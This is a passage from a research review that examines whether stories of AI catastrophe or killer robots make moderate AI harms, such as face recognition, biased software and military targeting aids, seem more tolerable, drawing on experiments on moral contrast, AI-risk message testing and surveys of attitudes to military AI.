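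The result has weaknesses. A menu of seven options is a kind of rating scale, and a student who picked 16 months may have meant only that this was a mild example of a robbery. No group sentenced the robber first, so the milder crimes may have made the students harsher, rather than the graver crimes making them more lenient. Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013) also argue in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* that people judge punishments, as well as crimes, by their rank among the others they have in mind, so even a prison sentence is not a perfectly fixed unit.

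### Harsher judgements after a worse wrong

Other researchers have found the opposite in larger studies. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, ran seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. In the first, 1,168 people read about Harvey Weinstein, a film producer whom more than 80 women had accused of violent sexual assault, and Louis CK, a comedian whom five women had accused of milder sexual misconduct. Participants judged each man on a separate page, some starting with Weinstein and others with Louis CK.

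| Judgement of Louis CK | Judged first | Judged after Weinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, from 0 (none) to 10 (the death penalty) | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| Moral outrage, from 0 to 10 | 5.94 | 6.53 |
| Support for banning him from the entertainment industry | 64.2% | 70.4% |

All three figures rose, which is assimilation. If people had judged Louis CK by contrast with Weinstein, the figures would have fallen. The difference in punishment is modest, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but the experiment's design makes it hard to dismiss. A stretched scale is an unlikely explanation, because the death penalty fixes the top of the punishment scale and the ban is a yes-or-no question. The participants who judged Louis CK first had not yet read about anyone else, so they serve as a control group, which most of the contrast studies lacked. Many of them must have heard of Weinstein already,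 but that would make the difference smaller.

Contrast appeared only when people judged the lesser wrong first. They gave Weinstein slightly more punishment after judging Louis CK (7.85) than before (7.57), but judging Weinstein first did not make Louis CK's wrong look better. The contrast was similarly lopsided in Heilprin and Erev's gambles, where nearly all of it came from the better bets.

In the next two experiments, Geiser and colleagues asked for prison sentences in years, with no upper limit. Participants chose sentences for pairs of crimes, such as the sexual assault of two children and the sexual assault of three. Assaulting two children got an average of 30 years when it came first and 38 when it came second. In all six pairs across the two experiments, the lesser crime got a longer average sentence when participants had just considered the worse one, but the difference was statistically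 reliable in only three. Anchoring could explain some of the effect, since a person who has just typed "40" may choose a similar number next.

### Reluctance to downplay

Geiser and colleagues have a different explanation. They think people worry that calling one wrong less bad than another will make them look, or feel, like someone who does not take such wrongs seriously. Calling one wrong worse than another carries no such risk. People therefore readily condemn more harshly when they go from judging a lesser wrong to judging a greater one, but are reluctant to condemn less harshly when they go the other way.

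The fourth experiment tested this with both crimes side by side on the screen, so that seeing one first could not affect the reaction to the other. Only the question varied. People said that the two criminals deserved equal punishment 35 per cent of the time when asked which deserved more, and 60 per cent of the time when asked which deserved less, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

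If people are protecting their moral character, the effect should depend on how much their answers reveal about it. Participants in the fifth experiment considered two drunk drivers, one who had killed one pedestrian and another who had killed three. Some said what punishment the drivers should receive, and others predicted what a court would impose. Among those who said what should happen, 46 per cent chose equal punishment when asked who deserved less, compared with 27 per cent when asked who deserved more. Among those who predicted the court's decision, the figures were 17 and 13 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

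The sixth experiment compared 12 kinds of wrongdoing. A separate group had rated each kind for harmfulness, for intent, and for how bad a person would have to be not to care about it. This last rating, which the researchers call moral-signalling relevance, best predicted the size of the effect. The gap in the table is how much the share of people choosing equal punishment rose when the question changed from "more" to "less".

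| Offence | Gap, in percentage points | How bad a person is not to care (0–100) | Harmfulness (0–100) | Intent (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School shooting | 25 | 92 | 98 | 98 |
| Vehicular manslaughter | 18 | 84 | 98 | 61 |
| Doctor prescribing the wrong medication | 14 | 64 | 91 | 44 |
| Online harassment | 9 | 67 | 76 | 94 |
| Teacher feeding children an allergen | 2 | 63 | 89 | 45 |

Vehicular manslaughter produced a large gap, so intent is evidently not essential. The severity of the harm also matters, since in a supplementary study about nurses who failed to give patients their medication, the effect appeared when patients died but not when they only got headaches. But the theory has trouble explaining why the doctor and the teacher produced very different gaps when they scored almost the same on all three ratings.

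The worry about seeming callous is realistic. In the last experiment, participants read about someone comparing two celebrities accused of sexual assault. An acquaintance asked the speaker whether the lesser offender deserved less punishment. Participants rated the speaker's morality 4.42 out of 7 when the answer was "much less" and 5.16 when it was no less. Meredith Whittaker reacted similarly when Geoffrey Hinton ranked Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI below his own.

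Geiser and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every alternative. Outrage at the first case may spill over onto the second when people judge one after the other. When both cases are on the screen, people may avoid the word "less" only because it sounds odd to call a terrible crime less bad. The main argument for reluctance to downplay is that it would explain both sets of results.

### From crimes to AI harms

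The Basque and American studies both had participants assign punishments, but got opposite results. Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that contrast is likely when people judge each case separately, while anchoring is likely when they reach one verdict from several pieces of information. But Geiser's participants also judged each case separately, and their judgements of the lesser crime moved towards the worse one. The types of crime compared seem a more promising explanation. Geiser mainly compared crimes of the same type, such as two robberies, while the Basque students judged a robbery after homicide and sexual offences. After judging a homicide, people can give a robber a light sentence with little risk of seeming lenient about homicide.

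If that is the reason, reluctance to downplay is less likely to protect people from the effect the critics describe, because extinction and face recognition are further apart than homicide and robbery. Geiser and colleagues did find a similar effect between crimes of different types, such as sexual assault and robbery, but they had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

The effect also depends on blame. Every case in these experiments had a culprit or someone accused of being one. In many extinction scenarios, the disaster is an accident. The moderate harms vary a great deal in how clearly someone is to blame. A company that builds a chatbot to deceive pensioners is an obvious culprit. A wrongful arrest after a false match is more like the doctor's mistake, because someone with a duty of care has harmed a person without meaning to. In gradual disempowerment there may be nobody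 to punish, since the loss of human influence would come from millions of reasonable decisions to let a machine do the work.

It matters just as much whether people think a decent person could be relaxed about the harm. Most would think badly of someone who was unconcerned about AI-generated images of child abuse, so they would probably be very reluctant to downplay that harm, even in a conversation about extinction. Many people are untroubled by surveillance cameras on lampposts, and few others would think badly of them for it. Nobody has tested this with AI harms, but the experiments on crime imply that talk of extinction is least likely to soften opinion on harms people already find shameful, and more likely to do so on surveillance, where opinion is divided.

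These experiments also do not show what happens when people hear about grave wrongs day after day. This matters because repeated exposure can reduce condemnation, as *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) found with news of transgressions.

### Condemning something and wanting to stop it

Even a real change in how severe people think a harm is may not change whether they tolerate it. Suppose someone opposes any police technology that she rates above 5 out of 10 for harm. If her rating of face recognition falls from 9 to 7, she opposes it as firmly as before, but if it falls from 6 to 4, she stops opposing it. An average drop of two points could therefore change the position of much of the public or almost none of it, depending on how many people start just above their own threshold.

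*Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2025) reports a series of studies on why conservatives are often more willing than liberals to ban practices they consider immoral, even when the two groups' moral views of the practice are similar. A researcher who measured only how wrong people thought a practice was would miss the difference in willingness to ban it.

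The best way to find out whether people tolerate a harm is therefore to ask about tolerance, or to watch what they do.

| Measure | An example for face recognition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a named practice | Should police be allowed to scan every face on your high street? | Misses changes among people far from their dividing line |
| Price to avoid it | What share of a month's pay would you give up to keep it off your street for a year? | Some people refuse to pay for what they regard as a right |
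| Choice between policies | Ban it, allow it only for serious crimes, or leave the rules as they are? | Depends on which options the researcher offers |
| Signing a petition | A real petition to the local council | Few people sign, so the study must be very large |

In a pilot study, Brewer and Chapman asked one group of students what portion of a year's tuition they would pay to avoid each of 120 hazards for a year. Tuition is a good unit because students know what it costs them and frightening headlines do not change it. Answers from richer and poorer people are also easier to compare as shares of tuition or pay than as sums of money. The researchers chose other questions for the main study, so nobody knows whether the contrast they found would have lowered the amount students would pay.

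When people are asked to choose between policies, all the options should concern the same harm. If the options are a law against extinction risks and a law against face recognition, someone may choose the first because it seems more urgent, even though she wants both. Her choice would be evidence of displacement, but it would not show that she had come to accept face recognition.

Petitions come closest to political behaviour, but studying them requires large samples. If 5 per cent of people would normally sign, a researcher would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop to 4 per cent. Geiser and colleagues had fewer people than that in all seven of their experiments combined.

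None of these measures distinguishes people who tolerate the cameras from people who don't object to them. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people both whether they object to the cameras and whether they would stop them if they could. If reading about extinction makes people less likely to object, contrast may be the reason. If they object as much as before but are less willing to stop the cameras, something else has changed their minds, such as a belief that the cameras will help prevent a catastrophe.

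## Experiments that show people AI catastrophe stories

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines about AI and then asked them to rate its dangers. They concluded that reading about catastrophe does not make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. Most of their results support that conclusion, but the measure closest to severity fell in one experiment and rose slightly in the next.

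### Five headlines

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening text of the story. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the manner of the *New York Times*. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi mention include biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. They don't mention police surveillance, so applying the results to street cameras is an extrapolation.

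The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, writing down 69 hypotheses in total before collecting the data so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

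In February they measured what they call capability by asking how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later decided that the answers might mix likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures.

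People who read the headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential risks higher on a five-point scale, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June. Without this effect, the experiment would be a weak test of whether catastrophe stories make immediate harms seem more tolerable by contrast. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | P | Adjusted P |
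|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect, but testing 69 hypotheses at that threshold can be expected to produce three or four false positives. The adjusted P accounts for the number of tests.

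Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. If anything, they suggest assimilation, in which people who read about catastrophe also think AI is more likely to cause ordinary harm. But only the February increase remains statistically significant after the adjustment, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi later found ambiguous.

### The rating closest to severity

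The critics' claim is about severity, so the impact rating matters most here. In May it fell by 0.42 points among people who had read the catastrophe headlines. The adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. Adjusting for many tests reduces false positives but makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. For anyone who wants to reassure the critics, missing a real effect is the more serious error.

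In June, with more participants, impact rose by 0.11 points, a change that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45). The published P value puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly 0.11 divided by 0.755, or 0.146. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.18 to 0.40.

The May P-value is too heavily rounded for the same calculation. If the May experiment was about as precise as the June one, its interval would run from about −0.71 to −0.13. Its P-value would be 0.004, which fits the published figure. Under that assumption, averaging the two experiments gives a fall of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.05. All these intervals are reconstructed from rounded figures, and Hoes and Gilardi did not publish them.

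The pooled interval is evidence against a large effect. Brewer and Chapman found a contrast of about 0.7 standard deviations for the first middling hazard. If ratings on the ten-point scale have a standard deviation of about 2, which is a guess, an equally strong contrast would lower them by 1.4 points, and neither experiment found a drop close to that size.

A small effect remains possible and could have political consequences. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and people oppose a practice when they rate it above the initial average, a fall of 0.16 points would move about 3 per cent of the public from opposing the practice to accepting it. A fall of 0.36 points would move about 7 per cent. These assumptions are the most favourable to the critics, since fewer people would change sides if the threshold for opposition were further from the average.

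Pooling also obscures a 0.53-point difference between the experiments' results. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred pairs of experiments like these. If the effect varies between settings, a fairer interval for its average is roughly −0.7 to 0.4. Half the May participants were British, which might explain some of the gap.

The May and June questionnaires also differed. In May, each participant, including those in the control group, rated one of the statements about existential risk. In June, everyone rated all of them, in random order. Many people in the June control group must therefore have considered several catastrophes before rating some of the immediate harms. In the range-frequency model, the first catastrophe a person considers causes most of the drop in their rating of a lesser harm. The June questionnaire could therefore have lowered the control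 group's ratings almost as much as the headlines lowered everyone else's, which would have hidden a real contrast effect. This explanation is speculative, but a future experiment could test it by leaving extinction out of the control group's questions.

In May, people also rated immediate harms as less significant but more likely after seeing the catastrophe headlines. Contrast would explain both changes, because extinction is worse than a biased hiring decision and, to most people, less probable. But neither change appeared in June, and with so many tests, chance could easily have produced the increase in likelihood.

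### Extinction rated no worse than bias

In the June results, people rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but gave the two roughly equal scores for impact. The benefits of AI got about the same impact score. These scores look very odd because, taken literally, they mean that people think a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software.

If people do believe that, contrast on severity can hardly occur, because they see the catastrophe as no more extreme than the harm beside it. More likely, people judged each outcome against others of its kind, as participants did when they rated a cruel prank as immoral as a war crime. "How significant" is also vague. A benefit can be as significant as a harm, and someone might give misinformation a 9 because it would affect everyone, without thinking it nearly as bad as extinction.

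This makes the impact results hard to interpret. A lower rating might only mean that people had stretched their scales to cover worse harms, and an unchanged rating might hide a change in how bad the harms seemed. Magnitude estimation would reduce the problem.

### What five headlines can show

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to today's. This claim is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, the finding is evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals. It leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, the choice of experts or the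 attention of regulators.

The experiments also tested only part of the claim about individuals. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts just once, and did not watch a film, follow a character through a disaster or return every week for more. By 2024 many of them had presumably already heard that AI might end the world, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines on people already familiar with the idea. They could not show how people would judge ordinary harms if the idea had never spread.

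The published results also do not cover tolerance. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and in May they added questions about AI policy. These are among the 19 outcomes they list, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The data are public, so other researchers can examine the rest. Even a clear effect on the petition would not show whether people had become more willing to accept a particular harmful practice, because someone who signs may be thinking of extinction, biased software or both.

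### Longer and more vivid warnings

In an experiment at New York University, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people think about it, and found little sign that it does. For the same paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One passage compared AI's likely power with that of nuclear weapons. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of how well they understood the articles, 97 readers of the Doomsday packet remained.

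After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for views of AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing.

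The result for society is the stronger of the two, both because of its size and because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different each time, and everyone answered them in the same order, so the later questions may have led to gloomier answers whatever people had read. For both results, the researchers did not compare changes within the Doomsday group with changes among people who had read neutral articles.

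A contrast effect would not predict a more negative view of AI as a whole, but the result does not rule one out. Someone who learns that AI might kill everyone has a new reason to think it is bad for society, but she might also care less about biased software than before. The researchers would have had to ask about biased software separately to detect that change.

Some questions about blame came closest to testing this. People read short accounts of AI causing harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility. If catastrophe stories lead people to excuse companies for ordinary failures, the company's share of the blame should have fallen. The data fitted no change about three times better than a change, which is modest evidence that the share did not change. However, people ranked different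 accounts before and after reading the catastrophe stories, and the rankings don't measure how much people minded the harm.

The Doomsday packet also barely changed people's answers about AI replacing human workers. The evidence on fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because many catastrophe scenarios describe loss of control. With fewer than a hundred readers, the experiment may have been too small to detect a change.

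*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a stronger exposure, an hour with a persuasive speaker. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections and questions to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked theirs. The paper reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

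The 89 audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the median from about 50 to about 70, though 54 people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved furthest. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

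These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the talk. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to hear about extinction, and some people may have agreed out of politeness. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so he was helping to evaluate his own event. The audience was also unusual before the talk, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 per cent.

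Kestin and Soares did not ask about lesser harms, so their survey cannot support or undermine the critics' claim. But it does suggest that newcomers would be the most useful people to study. If their views of extinction change most, any effect on views of surveillance should also be easiest to find among them. The audience could have answered an extra question about police face recognition in both surveys in a few seconds.

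Vividness might matter more than length. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of several short narratives about AI. The most compelling was an invented story, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports.

A story about one person's death could produce more contrast than a headline about extinction, because it is more vivid and easier to compare with one person's wrongful arrest. But it also gives people a victim to feel sorry for and perhaps someone to blame, and people seem reluctant to downplay lesser wrongs under those conditions. The test of narratives measured only how compelling the stories were. To find out how such a story affects views of the arrest, experimenters would have to show it to people and then ask them about the arrest.

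### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners want to know which messages will get people to sign petitions and write to politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

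One study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Because nobody gives a rating, the method avoids differences in how people use rating scales. People found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children, and found messages about existential risk least compelling.

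Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and he and his co-authors say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They worry about extinction too, and hope that campaigns on everyday harms will lead to safety tests and audits that also guard against catastrophe. A low score for existential risk suits that strategy. Their summary slightly overstates the results by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

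The test measured which messages people find most compelling, not how they judge one harm after thinking about another. Everyone saw messages on a mixture of themes, so no group saw only messages about jobs. The scores are also relative, so one theme can rise only if another falls. Existential risk could have come last even if everybody had found extinction twice as alarming and jobs three times as alarming.

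The result bears on the critics' first two premises, that people meet the catastrophe scenario and then judge moderate harms against it. People who find warnings of extinction uncompelling may not keep them in mind as a standard for judging other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them properly on AI. But people do not simply shut such warnings out, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants took the headlines seriously enough to change their ratings.

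The scores also suggest that mass death is not what puts people off, because messages about attacks with weapons of mass destruction got a middling score. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a weapon than a superintelligence. Contrast could therefore be stronger after a story about an AI-designed virus than after one about machines that escape human control, even if more people die in the second story.

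A larger British trial produced much the same order. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a preregistered experiment that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. The researchers measured participants' willingness to act after reading about an AI harm. On an index with environmental harms set at 100, jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

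Real signatures are better evidence about tolerance than ratings of impact. But the one-quarter figure covers the whole trial, so it does not show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than people who had read nothing alarming. Social Change Lab had planned to compare how well different harms, including surveillance, mobilise people, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding appeal on Manifund. A low score for extinction in that comparison could mean that extinction messages have no effect, rather than that they make people more tolerant of surveillance.

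*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports that American conservatives became "grudgingly willing to accept government regulation" after hearing a script about AI's present problems and future risks. Catastrophic risks seemed plausible to them only after the script described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script mentioned Hollywood.

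This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that future risks make present problems look tolerable, at least when people hear about the two together. But every participant heard about both, so the present problems alone may have persuaded them. Their willingness to accept AI regulation in general also doesn't show whether they would want specific limits, such as limits on how the police use AI.

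### How large an experiment would have to be

None of these researchers asked people whether they would accept surveillance or manipulation after reading about extinction. An experiment to test this would need at least three groups. One would read a catastrophe scenario, another would read something equally frightening but unrelated to AI, and a control group would read something dull. The second group is necessary because fear from any source might change people's answers. The control group should not see any mention of extinction before answering the question about surveillance.

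The groups would also have to be large. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5 per cent threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the standardised difference, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people required.

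| Standardised difference | People needed in each group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 30 | Brewer and Chapman's contrast for the first middling hazard |
| 0.25 | about 250 | Roughly the rise in Louis CK's punishment when people judged him after Weinstein |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | Opposition to a practice falling from 50 to 45 per cent |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 | Opposition falling from 50 to 47.5 per cent |

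It is reasonable to design experiments to detect a difference of 0.1, since a shift of five percentage points could decide a close vote on face recognition. Few experiments on AI messages have been large enough to do so. Social Change Lab's original budget allowed for at most about 200 people per message, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28.

Even Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment probably fell well short. Four equal groups would have had 1,200 people each, but with groups that large, the uncertainty in the impact result would imply that people's answers varied more than if they had picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random. So each person most likely answered only some of the questions. Judging by the reconstructed standard error, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in impact only if the change was about 0.4 points or more, close to the size of the whole fall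 in May.

Three groups of 1,570 would total 4,710 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total. To find out whether an effect lasts, the researchers would also have to question the same people again. If 30 per cent did not reply a week later, each group would need about 2,240 people at the start.

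## Killer-robot imagery and views of military AI

One version of the critics' claim concerns weapons. The killer robot of popular films is a humanoid machine that picks its own victims. Compared with that, software that only proposes targets for an officer to approve may look acceptable, because a person still makes the decision. These two are easier to compare than extinction and street cameras, since both help armies kill and raise the question of who decides. If a worse hazard makes a lesser one look smaller anywhere in AI, it is likely to do so here.

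### Weapons that fire and software that advises

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A person may supervise it and be able to override it, but it can attack without their input. It doesn't need AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gives people information to help them decide, for example by flagging a suspicious vehicle, forecasting enemy troop movements or recommending a strike. Armed forces use autonomous weapons only in the attack itself, but they also use decision-support systems earlier, for instance to draw up lists of targets.

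Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can both lead to the death of the wrong person. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier may fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills the farmer only if someone acts on it. To catch the mistake, that person needs enough time and information, and must be willing to disagree with the system. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, can reduce the human to a "passive approver".

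Suppose an officer works an eight-hour shift and one in ten of the software's proposals is wrong. With 24 proposals, she has 20 minutes for each. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors, she approves a wrong target about once every two shifts. With 960 proposals, she has 30 seconds for each. If she catches only 10 per cent of the errors, she approves about 86 wrong targets in a single shift. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why human approval of every strike may be a weak safeguard.

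Something like this may already be happening. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy told UN experts in its *General statement* (2024) that current conflicts had produced evidence of "nominal" or "performative" human control. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology arrived, though this does not prove that the technology caused the rise. Decision support looks less frightening than killer robots, but that does not show it is less dangerous.

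### Films, labels and opposition to autonomous weapons

In a 2018 experiment described on the website Good Authority, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether science fiction influences views of autonomous weapons. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about the films.

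Asking about films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The link with viewing habits is weak evidence that films change people's views, because people choose what they watch. The effect of question order among heavy viewers is better evidence, although it comes from a small part of the sample. Being asked whether you have seen a film is also a much weaker reminder than seeing a picture from it.

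Carpenter had run a simpler test in 2013, which she reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines choose targets, using dry military language for half of them and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question described a campaign to ban either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to either answer. However, with 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages near 50 is about six points, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

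These results do not settle whether the image affects views of military AI. Most Americans had seen killer robots on screen long before any researcher asked about them, so the experiments could only measure the effect of one more reminder. The experiments with headlines about extinction had the same limitation.

Context can change views of autonomous weapons when it gives people a reason to want them. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, which he defined in several ways. He summarises the experiment in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). This effect is closer to justification than to contrast, since people may accept a weapon they need without thinking any better of it.

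In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that, apart from the baseline, Horowitz had used only scenarios favourable to the weapons. She said Horowitz would have been the first to object to an experiment in which people first read about weapons that go haywire, turn on their masters or slaughter civilians. That experiment would be an unfair measure of public opinion, but it would come close to testing the contrast claim if the researchers then asked about targeting software.

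Later researchers also focused on autonomous weapons themselves. *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), for example, reports an experiment on how far Americans' attitudes to "killer robots" can shift. None of these experiments measured whether killer-robot imagery changes views of decision-support systems, so the contrast claim remains untested in this area.

Research on fiction more generally offers little support for the critics' view. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. The experiments were not about AI weapons, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening stories make people tolerate lesser harms.

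### What people think of the less dramatic systems

Jungherr and his co-authors asked about lesser systems, but without showing participants images of killer robots. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

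| Role of the AI | No lethal force | Lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units with no human involved |

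In every country, the autonomous lethal system got the lowest rating. Identifying targets was the most popular of the three lethal uses, and suggesting attacks came second. Even the autonomous system fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, where it averaged 3.89. (The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5.)

A contrast effect would produce this pattern, but so would a considered view that a machine killing on its own is worse than a machine giving advice. Every participant rated all six uses, so no group judged the targeting software without the autonomous system on the list. The question about identifying targets didn't mention how quickly the software works, so some participants may have pictured analysts studying a photograph for an hour.

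If the thought of killer robots made other military AI look harmless, the people who object most strongly to lethal autonomy might be unusually accepting of other military uses. Jungherr and colleagues measured this objection separately, using statements such as one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. For each standard deviation increase in objection, support for the autonomous lethal system was 0.17 standard deviations lower, and support for the three non-lethal uses was 0.04 higher. The higher support for non-lethal uses is in the direction the critics would expect, but the difference is tiny. Support for the three lethal uses together was 0.08 lower, but that figure includes the autonomous system, so we can't tell from it what these objectors think of targeting software on its own.

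People who saw greater risks in AI, including job losses and threats to human existence, were more supportive of its military uses, which the researchers had not expected. This result does not clearly support the critics. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in support for the autonomous lethal system, but only 0.13 in support for all six uses together. If killer robots were making lesser systems look acceptable by contrast, the link would more likely be weaker for the lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will, or that people who think AI is powerful see both its promise and its dangers. Their survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Belief in AI's benefits to society predicted support for the six uses much more strongly,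 with a corresponding figure of 0.63.

To test whether killer-robot imagery makes targeting software seem more acceptable by contrast, researchers could show one group a picture of a killer robot and another a neutral picture, then ask both groups only about the software. They should also tell some participants that an officer has 20 minutes to check each target and others that she has 30 seconds. Without that detail, participants may approve of human review without realizing that it can be too brief to be much of a safeguard.

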